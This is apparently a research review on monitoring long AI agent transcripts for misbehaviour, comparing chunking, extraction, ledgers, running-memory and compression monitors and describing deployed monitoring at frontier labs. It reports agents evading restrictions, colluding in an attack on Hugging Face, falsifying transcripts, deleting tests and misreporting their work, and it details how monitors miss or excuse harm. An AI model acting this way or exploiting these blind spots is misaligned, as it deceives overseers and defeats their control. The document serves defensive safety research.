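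The experimenters suspect that chunking helped most where the evidence was in one stretch of the run, though they did not measure this. If they are right, the gains would not carry over to the office move. Both approaches also used the same threshold, even though taking the highest of many scores produces higher scores. A lower threshold for the whole-transcript reading might have caught some of the same runs.

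Chunking takes little compute because it adds no text and full attention makes fewer comparisons on short inputs. Its main drawback is that it requires a stricter threshold. To keep false positives to 1% of harmless 30-chunk runs, a monitor whose errors are independent across chunks could flag only 0.03% of harmless chunks.

### Passing on suspicious passages

Aether, an AI safety research group, tried extract-and-evaluate monitoring after noticing that a monitor would quote incriminating lines from an agent's reasoning and then give the run a very low suspicion score. Aether passed the quotes to a second model, which received only the quotes and the programming task. The table gives the change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the best earlier monitor. A side task counts as subtle if an action-only monitor catches it less than half the time.

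| Extractor | Judge | All side tasks | Subtle | Not subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | +12.0 points | +18.2 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | +27.3 points | +38.1 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4.1 mini | not tested | +27.8 | not tested |

These are corrected figures. Because of a bug, Aether first reported a gain of 23.7 points for the combination in the top row, about twice the true gain, and understated the benefit of a stronger judge.

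The stronger judge adds little cost because it reads only a few quotes, but it can't make up for what the extractor leaves out. One side task was to make the code needlessly long, and recall on it stayed low because the extractor often left out the relevant lines.

A likely explanation for these gains is that agents mention their side task so openly that the monitor assumes the user asked for it. A judge that sees fewer of the agent's justifications can more easily notice that the side task doesn't match the assigned one. Transcript length doesn't explain the gains, since the programming tasks took a single step and the agents wrote 3,500 to 7,800 tokens on average.

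Follow-up experiments covered runs of up to about 40,000 tokens. Extraction worked best in seven of eight combinations of monitor and test, and it helped small monitors more than large ones. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on SHADE-Arena with the full reasoning and actions. Extractors on that benchmark fairly often treated the side task as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages.

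Ben-Levi and colleagues tested extraction on 1,037 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 carried out attacks chosen to be hard to detect, with all of the agent's reasoning removed. They sorted 1,200 failures by six small monitors into four kinds:

| What went wrong | Failures | Corrected by adding hints |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor did not notice the harm | 621 | 24% |
| It found only part of the harm | 34 | 21% |
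| It described the harm and then excused it | 273 | 23% |
| It recognised the harm but scored it too low | 272 | 32% |

More than half of the failures happened before judgement began, so a shorter input for the judge would not have prevented them. The hints in the last column come mostly from ordinary programs, which mark steps that use the same file, run security scanners over each step, and compare the agent's actions with a list of what the task allows. In the office move, a program could add up the payment calls and give the judge the exact total.

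Even with hints, the best of the six monitors caught only 51.8% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Once the hints covered much of what the monitor had to notice, a better judge became a better use of money than a better extractor. With GPT-4.1 mini in both roles, recall on a smaller sample was 18%. Replacing only the extractor with Qwen3.6-Flash raised it to 31%, and replacing only the judge raised it to 46%. Using Qwen3.6-Flash in both roles raised it to 51%.

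### Keeping a ledger

The main evidence for ledgers comes from the payment tests in *Paranoid Monitors*. Without a ledger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated harmful and harmless runs above 50,000 tokens almost the same, but adding one raised the difference to more than 1.5 points on the five-point scale for most of the four violations.

Results varied with the violation and the model. All seven models improved at detecting payments from a budget the user had ruled out. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest, gained little on tasks that needed more complex reasoning. For split payments, the ledger's neutral wording prevented the refusals that had left Claude Haiku 4.5 with almost no verdicts. But that wording sometimes made the payments look like a plain list of modest amounts, so the judge missed the attempt to get around a limit and gave a low score. The same failure could occur with the office move, even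 when the ledger included every amount.

The comparison probably overstates how much the ledger contributes. Yang and colleagues gave the first model separate extraction instructions for each violation, such as to look for misspelled addresses or split payments. The monitor without a ledger had only general instructions, which included the sentence "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious." That excludes many of the violations being tested, such as paying the wrong person. In Xu's experiments, one sentence about what to check raised accuracy by 25 points, so more specific instructions could account for much of the gain. A fairer test would give the same instructions to a monitor that reads the whole transcript.

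A gap between average ratings also doesn't show how many harmful runs a monitor would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate. A gap of 1.5 could come from a moderate rise in every harmful run's score or a large rise in only some of them.

### Rewriting notes at every step

*Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a simple running memory. A model reads the transcript in fixed-length excerpts. With each excerpt, it also receives the user's request and a summary of the run so far, then scores the agent's behaviour up to that point. Each new summary builds on the previous one.

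Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, trained a small model to do this before every action. They first called the system MAGE and have since renamed it ShadowMem. At step $t$ it computes

$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = J(a_t \mid m_t),$$

where $m_t$ stands for the notes, $s_{t-1}$ for the previous step, $a_t$ for the action the agent wants to take and $d_t$ for the verdict. The note-writer $M$ and the judge $J$ are the same model, Qwen3-4B, with different instructions. The monitored agent was GPT-5.1, and in the harmful tasks a user led it towards harm through a series of requests that looked innocent one by one.

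| Monitor | Harmful tasks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge that reads the whole transcript | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Notes, nothing trained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Notes, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
| Notes, both roles trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

Without training, the system blocked everything, and so did GPT-5 mini in its place, so a developer can't expect a useful monitor of this kind just from asking a small model to take notes. The case for training the note-writer as well as the judge is weaker than it looks, because the difference between 12.5% and 8.3% is probably a single task. All the percentages for harmful tasks are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests the test had about 24 such tasks.

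How many tokens running notes save also depends on the monitor they replace. In the earlier run of 500 steps with 1,000 tokens each, if the notes are 500 tokens long, the note-writer and the judge together read at least a million tokens and write up to 250,000. That is far less than the 125 million tokens read by a monitor that rereads everything at every step, but more than the half million processed by a single-pass monitor with prefix caching. Running notes could therefore take more computation than a cached transcript.

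Storing 500 tokens of notes as text takes about 2 KB, while storing Qwen3.8-27B's cache for the whole run would take about 33 GB. This difference in storage matters most to a company with thousands of agents that wait for hours between actions.

### TRACE against MAGE

A running memory has to decide what to keep before it is clear what will matter. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, avoid this by compressing the transcript only once it is complete. A compressor reads the transcript $\tau$ with 16 trained query tokens attached to the end, and turns it into 16 lists of numbers, $S = C(\tau)$. A second model, the reader, then reads the raw transcript again with $S$ attached and returns a probability of harm:

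$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(w^\top h(\tau, S)\big).$$

As in an activation probe, $w$ holds trained weights, here applied to the reader's final activation $h$.

Hong and colleagues compared TRACE with MAGE on texts from the LongSafety benchmark, limiting MAGE's notes to 512 tokens. From the shortest inputs to the longest, MAGE's safety rate, the benchmark's main score, fell from about 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell from about 79% to 76%.

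"Long" here means upwards of 8,000 words, far less than a 300,000-token transcript. The text was also in an artificial order, because the researchers had another model rate each paragraph's relevance and put the most relevant first. As the input grew, MAGE had to retain the evidence through more irrelevant text. This suits a test of forgetting, but the size of the drop is weak evidence of how MAGE would perform on ordinary agent logs.

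Wang and colleagues found no such decline in their own tests. The share of harmful tasks that succeeded stayed at 10% or less, even when the harmful requests spanned up to 24 turns. But they had trained MAGE on the same kind of attack, and most of their tasks were short.

A separate test by Hong and colleagues is more informative about what notes lose. They sorted LongSafety texts by how the evidence was distributed and measured recall, with 95% intervals of roughly 4 to 7 points either way:

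| Evidence in the text | Fine-tuned model that reads everything | MAGE | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few harmful passages among harmless ones | 44.8% | 50.2% | 61.3% |
| An early clue whose consequence comes at least four turns later | 39.3% | 35.8% | 63.1% |
| Passages that are harmful only in combination | 34.8% | 33.2% | 60.6% |

MAGE did relatively well when a single passage was enough to reveal the harm, but no better than an ordinary fine-tuned model without notes when it had to connect passages. The office move requires connecting passages, because the breach exists only in the combination of a limit and three payments.

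TRACE's advantage comes with higher memory use, because its reader goes through the raw transcript again and loses much of the saving that compression is supposed to bring. Hong and colleagues measured peak GPU memory of 32 GB for TRACE and 17 GB for MAGE, although TRACE was only about 10% slower. They also capped transcripts at 32,000 tokens. On a transcript ten times as long, the reader would need as large a cache as a monitor with no compressed record.

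The compressed record affects the verdict. Replacing it with the record of a different transcript of similar length and the same label lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 92% to 82%. TRACE is therefore better understood as a way to make a full reading more accurate than as a way to avoid one.

### How compressed records fail

| Failure | Measured or inferred | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
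| Early weak clues disappear | Lower recall measured, cause inferred | Train the notes on later verdicts, or reread the transcript | Less stable training, or a second full reading |
| A boundary splits the evidence | Inferred | Overlapping chunks, or a summary passed between them | More text to read, or no parallel processing |
| Neutral wording removes the signal | Measured | Explicit rules for the judge | Rules for each kind of harm, written in advance |
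| Errors carry forward | Measured for planted claims, inferred for ordinary mistakes | Rebuild the notes from the original log | Repeated reading |
| Nobody can trace an alarm to a passage | Inferred | Step numbers and exact quotes | Longer notes and stored logs |

**Early clues.** Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of early clues through the reward they used in training. An update to the notes earns credit for every later verdict that turns out correct:

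$$R(m_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \mathbf{1}[d_k = d_k^*],$$

where $T$ is the last step, $d_k^*$ is the correct verdict at step $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the credit fades. With no credit for later verdicts, 12.5% of harmful tasks succeeded instead of 8.3%. But the default setting was $\gamma = 0.25$, at which a verdict five steps later counts for only a thousandth as much as an immediate one. Nothing in that reward would teach a model to keep a spending limit for 388 steps. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.99 would give some weight to such distant verdicts, but it made training unstable and the monitor worse, with 16.7% of harmful tasks succeeding.

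Notes that are too short also lose clues. When Wang and colleagues doubled the training penalty for long notes, the share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose from 8.3% to 20.8%, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. The test was small, but it is the most direct evidence that compression itself causes monitors to miss harmful behavior.

If chunks are $L$ tokens long and the cuts fall at random, two steps $d$ tokens apart land in the same chunk with probability $1 - d/L$, or never if $d$ is larger than $L$. Overlapping the chunks by $v$ tokens keeps any two steps up to $v$ tokens apart in a shared chunk, but the monitor then reads about $L/(L-v)$ times as many tokens. In the office move, an overlap of half a chunk would double the reading and connect steps up to 30,000 tokens apart, which is far short of the roughly 233,000 tokens between the limit and the last payment. A summary passed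 from chunk to chunk can cover that distance, but the monitor then has to process the chunks in order, and any mistake in the summary carries over to later chunks.

**Neutral wording.** The split payments in *Paranoid Monitors* show this failure directly. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers related evidence that some models depend heavily on alarming words. It replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones in 1,139 agent runs and tested whether monitors that had stopped the agent too early would now stop it at the right time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model QwQ-32B had each stopped more than 60% of the original runs too early. With neutral wording, Gemini corrected its timing in 115 runs and QwQ-32B in 27. The paper concludes that open-weight models track the developing risk less well and rely more on vocabulary. This matters for cheap monitors,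 many of which are open-weight, but the counts don't show how many harmful runs each model stopped flagging altogether.

A judge given the explicit rule "add up all payments and compare the total with the limit" can work without alarming words in the ledger. But the developer must think of that rule in advance, and a general instruction to look for harm would not replace it. More suggestive wording in the ledger might help the judge catch harms nobody anticipated, but it could also bring back the refusals.

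An error in the notes can carry forward into the final verdict. If the note-writer records the electrician's 1,800 euros as 180, the final total comes to 3,780 euros and the judge approves the last payment. The judge can't find the mistake because it isn't given the transcript. Wang and colleagues found that false claims can enter the notes and influence later verdicts, and that training made this less common. No one has measured how often small models make ordinary copying mistakes over hundreds of rewrites.

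Rebuilding the notes from the original log corrects such mistakes. If a developer does this every 100 steps in a run of 400, the rebuilds require reading 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, or 1,000 in total, on top of the 400 that the monitor reads anyway. A ledger that only adds entries would take less compute, since no later update could change the limit, but it would grow with the run.

**Untraceable alarms.** A person who reviews an alarm has to find the evidence in the log. TRACE's 16 lists of numbers don't help with this, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the lists make auditing harder. Notes in plain language can have the same problem. For example, "3,700 euros spent so far" doesn't identify which payments to check, and nobody can read 240,000 tokens in the ten minutes assumed earlier for each alarm.

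Extraction largely avoids this because the judge works from passages of the transcript. In Ben-Levi and colleagues' version, the judge receives the exact tool call and output for every selected step. A running memory could store a step number with each entry for a few extra tokens, and a simple program could check that every quote appears in the log. The company would still have to keep the full transcripts, but text is cheap to store, and the company would need them anyway to rebuild the notes.

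## What deployed monitoring systems have shown

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly knew which runs were harmful, but a company that monitors its own agents doesn't know this. It can count the runs its monitors read, the alarms they raise and the misbehaviour that reviewers confirm, but it can't tell from its records whether a run that nobody flagged was harmful. Deployment reports are therefore good evidence about cost, workload and the kinds of misbehaviour that occur, and weak evidence about recall (the share of harmful runs that monitors catch).

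### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most powerful model at the time. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and reasoning. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1% came mostly from custom and local set-ups that the system did not yet cover.

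So OpenAI monitored nearly all of this traffic without a cheap model. It presumably pays much less than list price to run its own models, and its staff produce far fewer runs than its customers do.

The monitor found agents that worked around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, and wrote text that could manipulate the user. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in real use.

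In one case, an automated job asked an agent for the time hundreds of times. The agent eventually began replying with instructions of its own, including one to delete the folder that holds a computer's access keys. The monitor correctly flagged the run, but people disagreed about how to explain the agent's behavior. OpenAI thought it looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. Some outside readers thought the agent was trying to stop the loop, and others thought it was repeating attack examples from its training data.

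### Agents outside the count

The 99.9% figure applied only to coding traffic. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations in which agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so their quality made no difference there.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) date the first message on the agents' main shared board to 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. With that much warning, even a monitor that reads actions only after they are finished could have given staff time to stop the agents.

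OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence about recall in general. The company made the claim after the incident, when it already knew what the monitors had to find, and the claim is about the monitors it was running by then.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the system as it stood on 21 July. Cross (2026) reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* that METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agent traffic that went through an internal programming interface from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions.

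### More layers and a 20% surcharge

After the incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, one of the new safeguards described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the new system covers the riskiest work and adds about 20% to the compute that work uses. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra compute.

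The surcharge applies only to the work that the system covers. If that were a quarter of a company's agent computing, the total bill would rise by 5%. A frontier developer can evidently afford that for its most dangerous experiments, but extending the same monitoring to all customer traffic would cost far more. A much cheaper monitor could help there. If a monitor cost 1/229 as much, as Gleipnir 27B does compared with Opus 4.6 on short runs, the surcharge would fall from 20% to about 0.1%. The actual surcharge could be higher, because some of OpenAI's 20% may pay for investigating alarms, and a cheaper monitor wouldn't reduce that part.

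In March, OpenAI described a powerful model that read nearly all the coding traffic directly. By October, the company had a system with four layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers them from 0 to 3: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation. People respond to the final results.

The change matters for recall if each layer receives only what the previous one passed on. If each of the four automated layers passed on 95% of the harmful runs it received, people would see $0.95^4$, or 81%, of all harmful runs, even though every layer looks reliable when tested alone.

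OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Such an audit can estimate how much the monitors miss only if it includes a large random sample of activity that no layer flagged.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes monitoring as one of several safeguards, along with model alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment to protect against misaligned behaviour in the public release, and values monitoring mainly because it lets the company see misbehaviour.

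### Reading 1,300 transcripts after the incident

After the Hugging Face incident, investigators had to work out what about 1,200 agents had done together and why, which goes beyond a monitor's task of picking out a suspicious run. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels, which would be a billion tokens or more.

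The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and used roughly $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI. That is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for work on the messages. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that OpenAI raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, then to 400 million. At that last limit, models could have processed a billion tokens in two and a half minutes.

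Most of the $400,000 seems to have gone on asking many questions about the same text, since reading everything once would have cost far less. Opus 4.6 with written reasoning costs about $10 per million tokens in Ferrao and Kumar's comparison, so $400,000 would pay for reading a billion tokens 40 times. This is only a rough guide, because the investigators used other models. Gleipnir 27B could score 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each for about $360. If its scores are any good at that length, they might have helped the team decide which runs to open first, but they would not have explained how the runs were related.

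The AI readers made many mistakes, even though they were about as capable as the agents they were reading about. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, found that the readers' reports often left out key details, were wrong or overconfident, or were very hard to understand. The team tried to get the readers to present their evidence clearly, and checked the most important claims by hand.

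GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In a case Albergotti describes, one reader did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second reader then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

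This is the same failure as in the experiments where monitors described the harm correctly and then excused it. Adding a second reader didn't help, because it accepted the same false authority. In the backup run, a monitor could make this mistake if another agent had told the first agent to go ahead and use the release system's token. The monitor needs information about who is entitled to give permission, which the transcript may not contain.

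According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the transcript readers included an agent that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that the researchers don't believe it deceived them but cannot confirm this. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, so even an honest reader could not rely on every line.

A context window of a million tokens holds at most a thousandth of the evidence. The agents had divided their work among hundreds of runs, so the evidence for any shared plan was spread over many transcripts. Greenblatt reports that the team understood the broad structure of the agents' work only during the third visit, when they had a much more complete set of transcripts.

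A monitor that scores each run separately would also miss a plan spread over many runs, but it may still flag some of the runs involved. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. One such passage is enough to flag a run, even without information about the other agents. The difficulty of the investigation is therefore weaker evidence against cheap monitors than it might seem. It does suggest that a company should budget for investigating alarms, since understanding a serious incident can cost a thousand times as much as scoring the transcripts.

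### Misbehaviour in ordinary coding sessions

Most misbehaviour is much less dramatic. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions from Transluce's own work and the public SWE-chat dataset. Zhang used a language model to check the sessions for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and for what Zhang calls monitor evasion, where the agent weakens the monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission.

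| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a failing test, mentioned this in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests. To recognise the false report, a monitor has to see both the deletion and the agent's message to the user. Most runs in Gleipnir's benchmarks leave out such messages.

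Claude Fable drafted the instructions for Transluce's judge, using an informal description of each behaviour, annotated transcripts, and sample instructions for unrelated behaviours. The Transluce team then reviewed the draft and rewrote parts by hand. The final instructions define the behaviour, give a procedure for deciding whether it occurred, and include worked examples from sessions that people had checked.

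The judge marks whether the behaviour is present, whether the decision was close, and whether the case is severe. A case is severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into a live product. The team paid particular attention to false positives among severe cases when validating the judge, and two steps of its procedure were meant to remove them.

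That was a sensible priority, because false positives can easily distort the estimate of a rare behaviour. If a share $v$ of sessions contains the behaviour, a judge with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ flags a share

$$q = vr + (1-v)f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

For the 1.9% of public sessions that the judge flagged for severe monitor evasion, the true rate would be:

| False-positive rate | If recall is 100% | If recall is 80% | If recall is 50% |
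|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The judge flagged 0.0% of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, which means at most one, so its false-positive rate on sessions like these is probably below 0.2%. At 0.2%, about 10 of the roughly 95 public sessions it flagged would be false alarms. But the public sessions could be harder to judge, since a user might have given permission in a conversation that the judge wasn't given.

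Recall is less certain, because a judge that a team has refined to avoid false positives may miss more real cases. The true rate of severe cases could well be higher than 2%. The difference between the two sets of sessions is also hard to interpret, because the users, tasks and models may all differ. Similarly, Zhang warns against comparing models, because each one worked on a different, non-random part of the data.

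Hall and Thompson tested five models as auditors on MALT, the METR collection that the chunking experiment also used. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson concluded that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't look feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case.

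The estimate still depends on knowing the judge's error rates on the traffic being monitored. Suppose 2% of runs involve sandbagging. A judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 6.5% of runs, from which the formula would correctly recover the 2%. If the false-positive rate on the new runs were actually 6% but the company still assumed 5%, it would calculate a sandbagging rate of 3.3%. An error of one point is plausible, since Kimi K3's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 6% between two sets of test runs.

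Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. The researchers thought a different prompt would probably have solved this, but kept the original so they could compare their results with METR's. A company that switches to a newer monitor should check for refusals before relying on it. If the company's software treats a missing verdict as "no alarm", it will miss every harmful run that the monitor refuses to label.

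### Testing for missed harm

Companies have to create harmful transcripts themselves to learn about recall. According to GovAI, Anthropic and OpenAI test the offline monitoring of their internal agents by constructing transcripts that contain the kind of action a misaligned model might take and checking whether the monitors flag them. GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

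Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these synthetic attacks. GovAI points out that this isn't the share that people would see, because later filters can discard a transcript after a monitor has flagged it. Suppose the monitors flag 95% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 90% of what reaches them. The company would then act on

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 68\%$$

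of the attacks, even though the figure for its monitors is 95%.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is a useful minimum requirement, but employees may notice only the most obvious cases. If those cases make up 20% of misbehaviour, a monitor that catches all of them and 30% of the rest would flag everything employees flagged, but its overall recall would be $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.3$, or 44%.

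GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. METR has estimated the first of these for part of one company's traffic in July. GovAI also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, since the results mean little otherwise. This is the hardest recommendation to satisfy, because nobody has a collection of real attacks by misaligned models for comparison. Tests with short, obvious attacks would be particularly misleading for a long-context monitor, whose main weakness may be detecting attacks when the evidence is spread over distant steps.

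Users of Claude Code's auto mode notice when it wrongly blocks something, but they may never notice a harmful action that it allowed. Anthropic can therefore learn a lot about false alarms from users' complaints and overrides, but these won't reveal most of the misses. The same is true of any monitor whose feedback comes mainly from the people it interrupts.

### Where companies use small models

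Some deployed systems use small monitors, but most published examples monitor conversations rather than agent transcripts. The best documented is Anthropic's cascade for catching requests for help with weapons. Its first stage was a small model, which Cunningham and colleagues later replaced with a probe. Before that change, the cascade, newer models and other optimisations had together cut the extra computation for monitoring by a factor of 5.4 without making the system noticeably easier to get past.

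This is good evidence that a cheap first layer can work on a large volume of real traffic, but much weaker evidence that it can work on agents, whose misbehaviour may be visible only when steps far apart in the transcript are read together.

The first layer of OpenAI's October system is also cheap to run, but it uses activation probes, which can't show whether a separate small model could read and understand the transcript. Auto mode's checker reads only part of the transcript, so its results don't show how well a compressed memory would work.

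No company appears to have published results from a small monitor that reads whole agent transcripts in everyday use. The companies that publish the most about monitoring have the least need for one, because they own frontier models and can run them at cost. A business that rents its agents through an API has more to gain from a small monitor, because it would have to pay list prices for a frontier one and can't use activation probes. But it would have to test the monitor on its own transcripts, with little published experience to guide it.
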